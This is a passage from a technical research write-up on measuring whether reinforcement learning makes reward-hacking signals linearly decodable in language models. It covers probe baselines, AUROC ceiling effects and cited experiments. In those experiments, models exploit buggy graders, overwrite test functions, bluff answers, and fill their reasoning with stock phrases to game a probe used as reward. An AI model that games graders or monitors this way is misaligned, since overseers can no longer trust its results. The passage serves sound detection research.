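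It also makes sense to hold out whole training runs. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on data from three hacking runs, then used it as a penalty in new training. When they repeated the same three runs, the probe's average score on fixed responses did not drift. In seven runs with new seeds, it drifted down by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because the probe had partly learned features specific to the original three runs.

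Even on unseen problems, a probe can score well by detecting which problems lead to more hacking. Suppose a hard problem has nine hacks and one honest answer, and an easy problem has one hack and nine honest answers. A probe that scores every answer to the hard problem 1 and every answer to the easy one 0 has detected only difficulty. Yet of the 100 pairs of a hack and an honest answer, it gets 81 right, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90. Comparing only answers to the same problem leaves just the ties, so the AUROC drops to 0.5.

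Belenky and colleagues apply both safeguards. They split their 7,114 sessions so that no task appears in more than one part, and they compute the AUROC within tasks for a detector trained without the agents' written reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.72 both within tasks and across all tasks, so its performance did not depend on some tasks attracting more hacks than others. The check does not cover their main detector, which includes the reasoning and scored 0.947. Both detectors are linear probes on a small separate network that takes the session text as input, so neither is evidence about the agents' own activations.

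All of the main detector's positive examples come from the version of Terminal-Wrench that a language model had rewritten, while the negatives kept their original wording. The detector could therefore have scored better by learning traces of the rewriting, and a within-task comparison would not reveal this. The AUROC also rose from 0.947 to 0.965 when Belenky and colleagues excluded negatives from agents that had been instructed to hack but did not earn a reward by hacking.

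For a cue label, the within-task comparison uses matched prompts. Each problem appears once with a writable test file and once with a read-only one, and both versions stay on the same side of the split.

### Where to read the activations

The token position determines what a high score on the starting model can show.

| Position | What a high score supports | What could produce it instead |
|---|---|---|
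| Tokens of the cue | The model registers the cue while reading it | The probe recognises the word itself |
| Last token of the prompt | The signal is readable where the reply begins | Another difference between the two sets of prompts |
| Tokens of the reply | The model represents a hack as the text unfolds | Author, length or the visible wording of the hack |
| Token of the final answer | The signal is still readable when the answer appears | The probe reads the answer itself |

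A probe at the word "writable" should succeed on almost any language model, because the activations there have to reflect which word it is. This position is therefore mainly useful for checking the procedure. If the probe fails there even though the prompts clearly differ, the labels or the code probably contain a mistake. The position is more informative when the cue depends on several words, as with "not read-only".

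The last token of the prompt is a good position for testing the claim that RL taught the model to recognise an opportunity to hack, because the model has not yet begun its reply. The final tokens are often the same in every prompt, in which case the probe cannot succeed by detecting which token is at that position.

To detect a hack in progress, the researcher should probe tokens in the reply. But once the text contains a line that defines `run_tests()`, the probe can succeed just by detecting that line. To test for an earlier signal, the researcher should cut each shared reply just before the first token that reveals the hack, and cut honest replies at comparable points. The label then describes what the reply's original author went on to write, which may differ from what the probed model would write. For agents that use software tools, the tokens of a tool call are a natural choice, and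 Fel and colleagues fitted a probe there.

The answer to a mathematics problem usually has a single, well-defined position in the reply, which a program usually lacks. When the prompt leaks a number and the model repeats it, a probe at this position should compare replies that give the same answer with and without the leak. Otherwise, the probe may separate the leaked numbers from the others.

Beigi and colleagues avoid the problem of varying reply lengths by placing each finished solution in a new prompt that asks the model to assess it. Reading the last token of that prompt gives a comparable position across solutions and checkpoints. However, this measures what the model represents when asked to judge code, and the same information may not be present while it writes its own code.

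## Baselines that need no trained representation

Chance performance, an AUROC of 0.5, is rarely the right baseline for a probe, even one that scores 0.99. The score may be high because the procedure leaks labels into the test, the probe has memorised wordings, the text makes the answer obvious to any reader, or the cue alone is enough to predict hacking. Each of these explanations has its own baseline, and a probe's score means little unless it beats the relevant ones.

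### Shuffled labels

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels at random among the examples and repeat the whole procedure, including the rescaling of activations and the choice of layer. The held-out AUROC should then be about 0.5, because the activations can't predict random labels. A score well above that points to a leak. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies this check to probes for whether a model saw a benchmark in training, and attributes such leaks mostly to the rescaling or the way the data are split. The check does not detect near-copies of a prompt on both sides of the split if each copy gets its own random label, because the shuffled score stays at 0.5.

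A single shuffle gives one noisy number. Repeating it B times gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real probe) / (B + 1)

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099. The p-value formula comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. A researcher who reports the best of 36 layers should also take the best of the 36 in every shuffle.

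If a probe predicts the real labels but stays at chance when trained on random ones, the labels are related to the activations, but the model may not have computed the labels itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) fitted flexible attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, to predict a reasoning model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They reached 87.98% accuracy, against 31.85% for linear probes, and stayed at chance when trained on random labels. A probe powerful enough to solve the questions on its own would also fail on random labels, so this result doesn't justify the paper's inference that the probes read out information instead of computing the answer themselves.

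### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure what a probe can learn by itself, the random labels have to be learnable. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, achieved this for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Knowledge of grammar is no help. The probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag. They then define

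selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real tags but made the probe much better at memorising the random ones.

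A similar control task works for the made-up coding prompts. Suppose 40 different sentences state whether the test file is writable, 20 for each answer, and all 40 appear in both the fitting and the test data. The control task gives each sentence a random label. If the probe's AUROC is 0.99 on the real labels and 0.98 on the random ones, the probe may just have memorised the 40 sentences. Holding out some of the sentences for testing rules out memorisation, because the probe can't predict the random label of a sentence it hasn't seen, and its control AUROC falls to about 0.5.

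Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, so a change in either accuracy can make selectivity differ between two checkpoints. Between ELMo's first and second layers, the linear probe's accuracy on the real task fell from 97.2% to 96.6% while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words were harder to identify in the second layer, which hurt the control task more. RL could likewise raise selectivity by making a prompt's wording harder to recover, without making the hack-linked signal easier to read. Reporting both accuracies for both checkpoints is safer.

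Pimentel and colleagues object to the control task itself because its ideal solution is a pure memoriser and because it doesn't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.48% on a control task. It would have been the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that the activations already encode word identity, which determines the random tags, so a high control score is not entirely due to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to encode the labels given the activations instead of subtracting a control score, so labels that a probe has to memorise take more bits.

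A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". For a hack-linked signal, high selectivity is weaker evidence than this suggests, because a probe that has learned only to spot the word "writable" can also be highly selective.

### Classifiers that see only the text

A text baseline gets the same labels and the same data split as the probe but no activations. It can be a string match, a logistic regression on word counts, or a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Word counts usually come with TF-IDF weighting, which gives more weight to words that few of the texts contain. (*hacktrace* (2026) compares its detector of reward hacking in code with baselines of all these kinds.)

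Such baselines can be nearly as accurate as probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones and got more than 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. Paraphrasing the prompts brought accuracy back to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had largely learned how people phrase the prompts in malicious datasets.

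This shows what those probes learned from those datasets, not that the models have no representation of harm. A better dataset can give a different result. XSTest contains harmful and harmless prompts that share alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier Tsatsos tried had an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes had between 0.878 and 0.931. On prompts from another source, the same classifier scored 0.640 and the probes between 0.669 and 0.840, so the probes still did better, but by less for some models.

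A weak text baseline makes any probe look good. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text scored 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe needs fewer labels because the language model has already learned how words relate to one another, whereas a word-count classifier starts without that knowledge. If the question is whether the signal is visible in the text at all, the text classifier should get as many labels as it can use and the same tuning effort as the probe. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) uses the same rule to choose its text classifiers' settings and the probe's layer and penalty.

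### Beating the best surface classifier

Braun turns the text baseline into a general rule: a probe gets credit only for what it adds to the best classifier built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. That classifier combines four kinds of feature. They are the average of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed them), counts of short character strings, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and measures of how predictable an unrelated language model finds the text. Excess separability at a given layer is

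Δ = probe accuracy at that layer − accuracy of the surface classifier

with both measured as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. On WikiMIA, a benchmark for detecting training data, the surface classifier reached 0.855 using nothing that the model's layers had computed. The two halves of WikiMIA come from different periods, so their topics and vocabulary differ. A probe that scores 0.86 there has found almost nothing of its own.

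Δ is still unsafe as a test statistic. In Braun's simulations, where no true effect existed, a test on the largest Δ across layers gave false positives in 3% of runs with 96 surface features and in 99% with 1,200. More features are harder to fit from a few hundred examples, so the surface classifier's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, and the probe's lead grew although the probe had not improved. Fixed margins have the same weakness. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), for example, requires a probe to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 percentage points, but a probe can clear that margin because the researcher fitted the text classifier badly.

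In a comparison between two models, part of this problem disappears. If both read the same texts, the text baseline has a single score T, and

(A₁ − T) − (A₀ − T) = A₁ − A₀

where A₁ and A₀ are, as before, the probe's AUROCs on the RL-trained and the starting model. The choice of text baseline can't create or hide a difference between the models. It does affect what the difference means. RL may have made surface wording easier to read at the chosen position, and the probe may have picked that up. Braun found that the readability of surface differences varied by as much as 29.1 percentage points between layers of one model, so it is plainly not a constant of the text. A value of T near 1.0 is also a warning about the dataset. When a word count solves the task, both models will probably score near the ceiling, and the comparison will have little chance of finding a change.

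### A network with random weights

A probe's input is thousands of numbers that mix information from all the earlier tokens, and text baselines don't account for this mixing. Some of it happens in any network with the same architecture, even an untrained one. Fitting the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights shows how well the probe can do without anything the model learned in training.

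In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a large vector to the activations of one of nine sentences in a prompt, then used a linear probe at the end of the prompt to identify the altered sentence. Chance accuracy is 11.1%, and the probe scored 11.3% with shuffled labels. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 37.2% before any training and 98.3% after 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining. Over a quarter of the rise from 11% therefore came with the architecture rather than from training, which is not visible from the shuffled-label score alone.

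*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but that no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed from this baseline. The paper warns against concluding that the remaining layers lack the information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. The baseline measures how much the trained model adds. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives the same explanation for scores of 0.60 to 0.68 in untrained models, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in trained ones.

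A researcher can randomise all the weights to test what the architecture alone can do, or keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers to test what the layers learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports an experiment on place names with a small model, in which the trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in geographical coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. When prompts differ only in the word "writable", enough information from that word's embedding may reach the last token for a probe on a random network to do well.

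*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) treats a gap in probe performance between a trained model and a random network as evidence that pretraining supplied the information. That inference works if the model has only been pretrained. For an RL-trained model, the gap also includes the effects of RL and any fine-tuning, so a random network can't replace the starting model as a baseline.

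### A detector of the cue alone

The remaining baseline matters when the probe's label is hacking itself and the cue is strongly linked to hacking. As in the earlier example with 45 hacks on 50 writable prompts, recognising the cue can then be enough for a high AUROC. How high depends on how often the model hacks when the cue is present. Suppose the cue appears in 100 of 200 prompts, and the RL-trained model hacks on 98 of these and on none of the others. For a detector that knows only whether the cue is present, each hack outranks the 100 uncued prompts and ties with the 2 cued prompts that did not lead to a hack, so

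AUROC = (100 + 2/2) / 102 ≈ 0.99

The detector cannot distinguish cued prompts that lead to a hack from those that don't, so its AUROC among cued prompts alone is 0.50. A probe for hacking with an AUROC of 0.99 on this data may have learned only to detect the cue.

If the model hacks on only 40 of the 100 cued prompts, each hack still outranks the 100 uncued prompts but now ties with 60 cued ones. The AUROC falls to (100 + 30)/160, or about 0.81. In general, when half the prompts have the cue and the model hacks on a fraction r of them and nowhere else, the cue alone gives

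AUROC = (3 − r) / (4 − 2r)

The cue-only score that a probe must beat rises as the model hacks more reliably. RL tends to push the hacking rate r towards 1, so this score rises over a training run even if no representation changes. A researcher who fits a probe for hacking at successive checkpoints could mistake that rise for a representation forming.

Reporting the AUROC within cued prompts avoids the problem. Suppose r = 0.4 and there are 100 prompts of each kind. A probe that ranks all cued prompts above all uncued ones and scores 0.87 among the cued ones has an overall AUROC of (100 + 0.87 × 60)/160, or about 0.95. The 0.87 is the informative figure. With r = 0.98, the AUROC within cued prompts is hard to estimate because only two in every 100 cued prompts get an honest reply, so collecting 100 honest replies would require about 5,000 cued prompts.

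Shuffling labels within groups can also show how well a probe scores from a confound alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position and refits the probe. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. For reward hacking, the researcher would shuffle the hack labels separately among cued and uncued prompts. The refit probe can then learn the cue but not what distinguishes hacks from non-hacks within each group, so its score should be close to the cue-only score.

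### A planted bug in an arithmetic grader

A small 2026 experiment shows that these baselines can change the interpretation of a near-perfect score. A researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to evaluate sums. The grader had a deliberate bug that made it accept both the correct answer and the value obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it would accept both the correct value, −5, and 55.

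At first the model never produced the wrong value, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. The researcher then put that value in the prompt as the answer of "a previous attempt", added a worked example that copied it, and lengthened the sums to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the hacking rate rose from 0 to 1 and true accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0. The model had stopped calculating and replied with only the hinted number.

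The researcher labelled the trained model's replies as hacked or honest and fitted a logistic-regression probe at each layer. The fitting and test sets shared no prompts.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, average over generated tokens (best layer) | 0.998 |
| Probe, first few generated tokens | 0.996 |
| Probe, last token of the prompt | 0.565 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 0.54 |
| Size of the answer | 0.98 |
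| Model's own output probability | 0.91 |
| String match between hint and answer | 1.0 (100% correct) |

The gap between 0.998 and 0.54 makes a leak or overfitting unlikely. But the string match is perfect, and the size of the answer does nearly as well as the probe because turning minus signs into plus signs makes the result larger. The 0.996 from the first few tokens isn't an early warning, since a hacked reply is only a few tokens long and those tokens already include its answer.

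The researcher also tried to produce a harder-to-spot hack by requiring at least four lines of working. The hack rate stayed at about zero, apart from one brief rise to 0.06, and true accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The experiment used one small model on one synthetic task, with one seed per run, so it is weak evidence about whether larger models learn disguised hacks.

The experiment did not include a hack probe on the starting model, so we can't tell from the 0.998 score whether RL made hacked replies linearly decodable, strengthened or moved an existing representation, or did neither. The researcher did compare the model before and after RL, but in a separate run without the bug and only on correct answers. A probe on the starting model would quite possibly score near 0.998 on the same replies, since a bare number looks so different from a page of working, but that is a guess until someone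 tests it.

The probe's score of 0.565 at the last prompt token does not establish the researcher's conclusion that the model decides to copy while generating. The account describes no prompts without a hint, so the presence of a hint could not help the probe predict which replies would be hacks. If the model was about equally likely to copy on every prompt, no probe at that token could have predicted this, even if the model represented the hint perfectly and was already set to copy it. Testing whether RL changed how the model represents the hint would require prompts with and without one, and a probe for the hint on both models.

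## Fitting a new probe on each checkpoint

Refitting trains a probe for the hint on both models, which the arithmetic-grader experiment did not do. This gives one held-out AUROC before RL, A₀, and another after it, A₁. Comparing them is fair only if the researcher chooses both probes' settings by the same rules.

### The procedure

1. Divide the problems once into fitting, validation and test sets, and keep this division for every checkpoint.
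2. Run the texts through each checkpoint and save the activations at the chosen token position in every layer.
3. For each checkpoint and layer, rescale the activations using averages and spreads from the fitting set, then fit one probe for each penalty strength on a fixed list.
4. Choose the penalty and the layer by validation AUROC, with the same rule for every checkpoint.
5. Score the chosen probe once on the test set and compute A₁ − A₀.
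6. Resample the test problems to get an interval for the difference.
7. Repeat the RL run with several random seeds and probe each resulting model in the same way.

The researcher chooses each checkpoint's penalty strength from the same list, because using a single value for all of them could favour one checkpoint. If RL doubled every activation, for example, a probe could produce the same scores with weights half as large, and the usual penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, would fall to a quarter. Rescaling the activations removes a uniform change like this, but not every change in their shape. If the best value for any checkpoint lies at the end of the list, the researcher should extend the list for all of them.

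Checkpoints from early in the run are worth saving. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that in one run of RL on mathematics, about 86% of the total strengthening of internal features happened in the first 50 steps. A series of checkpoints that starts at step 200, like Bangera and Gupta's, could miss most of a similar change.

### Choosing the layer

Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.80 at each of 36 layers, and the test set has 100 examples of each class. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best of the 36 scores would average about 0.87. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller. Trying fewer layers also reduces it. Wong and colleagues tried five of their model's 36 layers, and under the same assumptions the best of five scores would average about 0.84.

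Choosing the best layer on test data for both models inflates their scores by different amounts, because AUROC varies less near its maximum of 1. With a true AUROC of 0.95, the best of 36 layers would average about 0.98. A true gain from 0.80 to 0.95 would then look like a gain from 0.87 to 0.98, or about 0.12 instead of 0.15. Choosing the layer on validation data removes this bias because the test examples play no part in the choice.

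Validation data don't help if the researcher chooses the layer on the RL-trained model alone. Here are invented scores for two layers:

| Model | Layer 20 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RL-trained model | 0.96 | 0.98 |

At layer 27, the RL-trained model's best layer, RL seems to raise the probe's score by 0.08. At the starting model's best layer, RL seems to lower it by 0.01. When each model is probed at its own best layer, the gain is 0.01. Researchers should use this last comparison to test whether RL made the signal linearly decodable at all, because a score of 0.97 at any layer before RL shows that the signal was already decodable. For a claim about where in the network the signal is available, they should report both models' scores at every layer.

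### The uncertainty of the difference

Both models read the same test problems, and a problem that is hard for one probe is often hard for the other. The errors in A₀ and A₁ therefore partly cancel in the difference:

SE(A₁ − A₀)² = SE₁² + SE₀² − 2ρ·SE₁·SE₀

where SE is a standard error and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If both standard errors are 0.02 and ρ is 0.8, the difference has a standard error of about 0.013. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.028 and could hide a real gain.

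A paired bootstrap accounts for this correlation without a formula. The researcher draws problems from the test set at random, with replacement, until the new set has as many problems as the original, and includes all the texts for each problem drawn. The researcher then computes A₁ − A₀ on the new set and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Resampling whole problems matters when each problem has several answers. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) compared two reward schemes using 16 answers to each of 500 arithmetic problems. One scheme led by 2.8 percentage points. Treating all 8,000 answers as independent gave p < 0.001, but using one answer per problem gave p ≈ 0.18. A bootstrap over problems uses all the answers without treating them as independent.

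The bootstrap fails when a probe separates the test set perfectly. Every resample then also has an AUROC of 1.0, so the interval has zero width however small the test set is.

The bootstrap describes uncertainty about the test problems for one pair of models. A general claim about RL also needs an estimate of how much results vary between runs. Suppose three RL seeds give gains of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09. The average is 0.05, but a standard 95% interval based on three values runs from −0.05 to 0.15. Five seeds with the same spread would halve the interval's width. The bootstrap is still needed because the seeds all share one starting model, so a chance error in A₀ shifts every gain by the same amount without affecting their spread.

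How the data is split into fitting and test sets also adds noise. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* followed a model through pretraining with a probe for moral content, using four random splits of the same 200 sentence pairs. Average accuracy first reached 0.70 at step 4,000 with two of the splits and at step 7,000 with the other two.

### Why a near-perfect AUROC hides change

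As before, suppose that the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. Let d′ be the distance between the class averages, in standard deviations. The score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one also follows a bell curve, with an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

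AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal value falls below z.

When AUROC is already close to 1, it barely rises as separation grows. If RL increased d′ from 4 to 6, AUROC would rise by only 0.002, from 0.998 to 0.99999. The same proportional increase from d′ = 1 to d′ = 1.5 would raise it from 0.76 to 0.86.

A larger test set helps only up to a point. With 200 examples in each class, there are 40,000 positive–negative pairs. The probe would misrank about 94 of them on average at d′ = 4, and fewer than one at d′ = 6. Most test sets of this size would therefore give an AUROC of exactly 1.0 at d′ = 6 and couldn't distinguish it from d′ = 8.

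An A₀ of 0.998 is enough to refute the claim that RL made the signal linearly decodable. But two scores near 1.0 can't rule out that RL strengthened the representation.

### Measures that still move near the ceiling

The simplest remedy is to report d′ itself, which has no upper limit. It is the gap between the two classes' average held-out scores, divided by the pooled standard deviation of those scores. The raw gap, often called a margin, is less useful because it also grows when the activations or the probe's weights grow. A histogram of the scores will show whether the bell-curve assumption is reasonable.

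Another option is to fit the probes on fewer examples. For a probe whose direction is the difference between the class averages, the effect is easy to estimate. Assume that the activations vary equally and independently in all D directions, and let d be the separation along the ideal direction. With n examples per class, errors in the averages tilt the fitted direction, and the separation on new data falls to about

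d² / √(d² + 2D/n)

With D = 4,096, this gives:

| Examples per class | AUROC if d = 4 | AUROC if d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.998 |
| 2,000 | 0.994 | 0.99997 |

The difference between the two models is clear with 20 examples and nearly invisible with 2,000. The numbers will differ with real activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. The researcher should average over many small fitting sets and use the same sets for both models.

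Description length, the measure from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, summarizes this kind of learning curve in one number. It is the total number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. Each of the first few labels takes one bit. Both sides then fit the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next batch, at −log₂(probability given to the correct label) bits per label. They refit the probe after each batch. If the signal is easy to extract, later labels need almost no bits, so the total is small. Both checkpoints should get the labels in the same order.

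Harder held-out cues also leave room for probe accuracy to improve. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates*, average accuracy on sentence pairs that differed in one morally loaded verb, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted", reached about 0.95 by step 4,000 of pretraining and then hardly changed. Accuracy levelled off at 0.77 on pairs whose moral meaning depended on several words. For writable test files, the harder cues could be phrases like "not read-only", or test suites whose gaps the model has to infer. A gain on these would show that RL made the harder cues more decodable, but it wouldn't show the same for the word "writable".

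*When Probing Accuracy Saturates* mainly proposes adding random noise to the activations and finding the smallest amount that pushes a probe's accuracy below 0.6, which it calls the critical noise. Under the bell-curve assumption, critical noise is closely related to d′. If s is the standard deviation of the activations along the probe's direction within each class, noise with standard deviation σ reduces the separation to d′/√(1 + σ²/s²). Accuracy drops to 0.6 when the separation reaches about 0.51, so for large d′ the critical noise is roughly 2·s·d′. With s = 1, it is about 7.8 at d′ = 4 and 11.8 at d′ = 6, which makes the widening that AUROC misses easy to see.

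A coarse list of noise levels can still hide a difference in critical noise. The original list was 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, with 10 recorded for any probe that survived every level. Both values in the example would be recorded as 10. Calculating critical noise directly from the probe's scores avoids this.

The factor s causes a more serious problem, because critical noise rises when the activations get larger, even if the classes are no better separated. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000 of pretraining, average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which looked like a change that had not shown up in accuracy. After the noise was matched to each layer's activation size, the average instead rose slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0. The paper still calls raw comparisons between checkpoints at the same layer safe, which is hard to reconcile with this result. RL can change activation sizes too, so each checkpoint's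 activations need rescaling before noise is added.

Some evidence for the measure remains after that correction. Fine-tuning one model on three collections of text gave peak probe accuracies between 0.74 and 0.75, but the version trained on repeated moral statements had lower critical noise than the one trained on moral stories. After adjusting for activation size, the difference was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91. For a linear probe, d′ is simpler and provides much the same information.

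### A correctness probe that improved during RL

In a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to combine three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The model had already learned the task from worked examples. After 100 steps of RL with a program that checks the equation, the model's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

They fitted logistic-regression probes to predict whether the model's next answer would be correct, keeping all the answers to a problem on the same side of the split. At the marker that ends the written reasoning, AUROC was 0.912 before RL and 0.982 after it. (A table in the same work gives 0.904 and 0.980.) Under the bell-curve assumption, d′ rose from about 1.9 to 3.0, an increase of more than half. The change is visible in AUROC because the starting model's AUROC was well below the maximum of 1.

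Other positions gave different results. At expressions of confidence such as "perfect" or "this works", AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.852. At random positions in the reasoning, it stayed at 0.562.

The label in this experiment depends on each model's own next answer, so the two probes appear to have been given different texts. RL may have made the text of correct and incorrect reasoning differ more, which would raise the AUROC even if the model represented any given solution no better than before. In a further experiment, Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score as the reward, and the model filled its reasoning with stock phrases that had previously accompanied correct answers. In one run, the probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while the average score from the checking program fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The probe had evidently learned something about style, which makes it more plausible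 that a change in the text raised the AUROC.

Comparing the checkpoints on the same text would show how much of the rise in AUROC remains. Even if all of it remained, the starting AUROC of 0.912 means that RL strengthened a signal that a probe could already detect.

### Precursors of hacking

Beigi and colleagues report something closer to a new representation. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems using a grader with three known weaknesses. One exploit returns an object that counts as equal to anything. The probes' held-out AUROCs peaked at 0.86 for judging correctness, 0.90 for predicting the grader's verdict and 0.85 for finding an exploit.

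They report that the three became decodable in that order, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. Sustained hacking, which they define as a hacking rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164.

For each capability and layer, the probe was a single direction, computed at step 200 as the difference between the average activations of high-scoring and low-scoring examples, and applied to the other checkpoints without refitting. This favours late checkpoints, much as choosing a layer on the RL-trained model does. If the starting model represented the grader's likely verdict along another direction, the capability would seem to emerge only as that representation moved towards the step-200 direction. Without a probe fitted at step 0, we can't tell from the three AUROCs whether the capabilities were decodable before RL.

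The model's answers to their questions suggest that it may have had some of the capability before RL. They measured how often its answers about a fixed set of hacks showed all three capabilities. The rate rose to about 0.77, but their "honest baseline" was already about 0.15. When they switched a hacking model to random rewards, the rate fell back towards 0.15, not to zero. This fits better with their claim that RL amplifies the capability than with their claim that RL induces it.

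They also tested whether the directions matter for behaviour. To remove a direction v from an activation h, they computed

h′ = h − α(v·h / ‖v‖²)v

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and α sets the strength of the removal. Removing the directions for all three capabilities lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than any of the control directions did. Coding accuracy without the exploitable grader fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction for coding success reduced it to 0.44. The intervention also suppressed partly correct solutions that passed the grader and increased ordinary failures, so Beigi and colleagues do not call it a clean fix.

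The ablation is good evidence that hacking in the RL-trained model depends on something along these directions. It doesn't show that RL created them.

In another test, Beigi and colleagues changed the reward partway through training. When they began rewarding the intended task, the hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, while the rate at which the model showed all three capabilities stayed near 73%. After 80 steps they restored the exploitable reward, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. RL can evidently change how often a model hacks without much changing what it can report about the grader.

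### Tracking features without labels

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looks for changes without choosing a signal in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. The researchers trained one autoencoder on activations pooled from the starting model and 12 later checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. Because all 13 checkpoints shared the same 12,288 features, the researchers could compare each feature's average strength before and after RL.

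Substantial change was concentrated in roughly ten features. The largest change in any feature grew from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The strengthened features mostly concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around mathematical expressions. (Another table lists changes of up to 0.81 for single features, so the pattern across layers is easier to trust than the sizes.)

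A probe can improve a lot even when a feature's average strength barely changes. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.5 on every prompt before RL, and afterwards 1 on prompts with a writable test file and 0 on the rest. If half the prompts have a writable test file, the average stays at 0.5 and the study would record no drift, but the AUROC of a probe along that feature would rise from 0.5 to 1.0. The autoencoder also failed to reconstruct just over half of the variance in the activations, and RL could have changed that part too.

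The study is some evidence that RL on mathematics doesn't rewrite a model's representations wholesale, and it gives a reason to look closely at late layers. It can't replace a probe trained on labelled examples to detect a particular signal linked to reward hacking.

### Few direct tests of a prompt cue

Few experiments refit the same probe for a hack-linked prompt cue before and after RL. Bottman and Oblomkov ran a similar experiment with logic puzzles in which a model has to decide whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. They reward the answer "derivable" even without a proof, so the model can bluff when the goal isn't derivable. Each underivable puzzle differs from a derivable one by a single term in one rule, so the two sets are well matched for probing. Their main result comes from a frozen probe, which could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle after the model had learned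 to bluff.

Wu and Tang compared the right three models: the starting model, one trained without the loophole and one trained with it. The directions they fitted separately on each were nearly identical. But these directions represented general concepts, such as taking shortcuts, and they fitted them on everyday sentences unrelated to code. They validated the directions on only 20 held-out pairs per concept. All 20 were correct, but a direction with a true accuracy of 86% would also get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

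Neither experiment measures how well a linear probe can detect permission to overwrite `run_tests()` before and after RL. Anyone who already has the checkpoints could measure this with little compute by running matched prompts, with and without the permission, once through each model and fitting a few hundred logistic regressions.

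## Applying the starting model's probe to the RL-trained model

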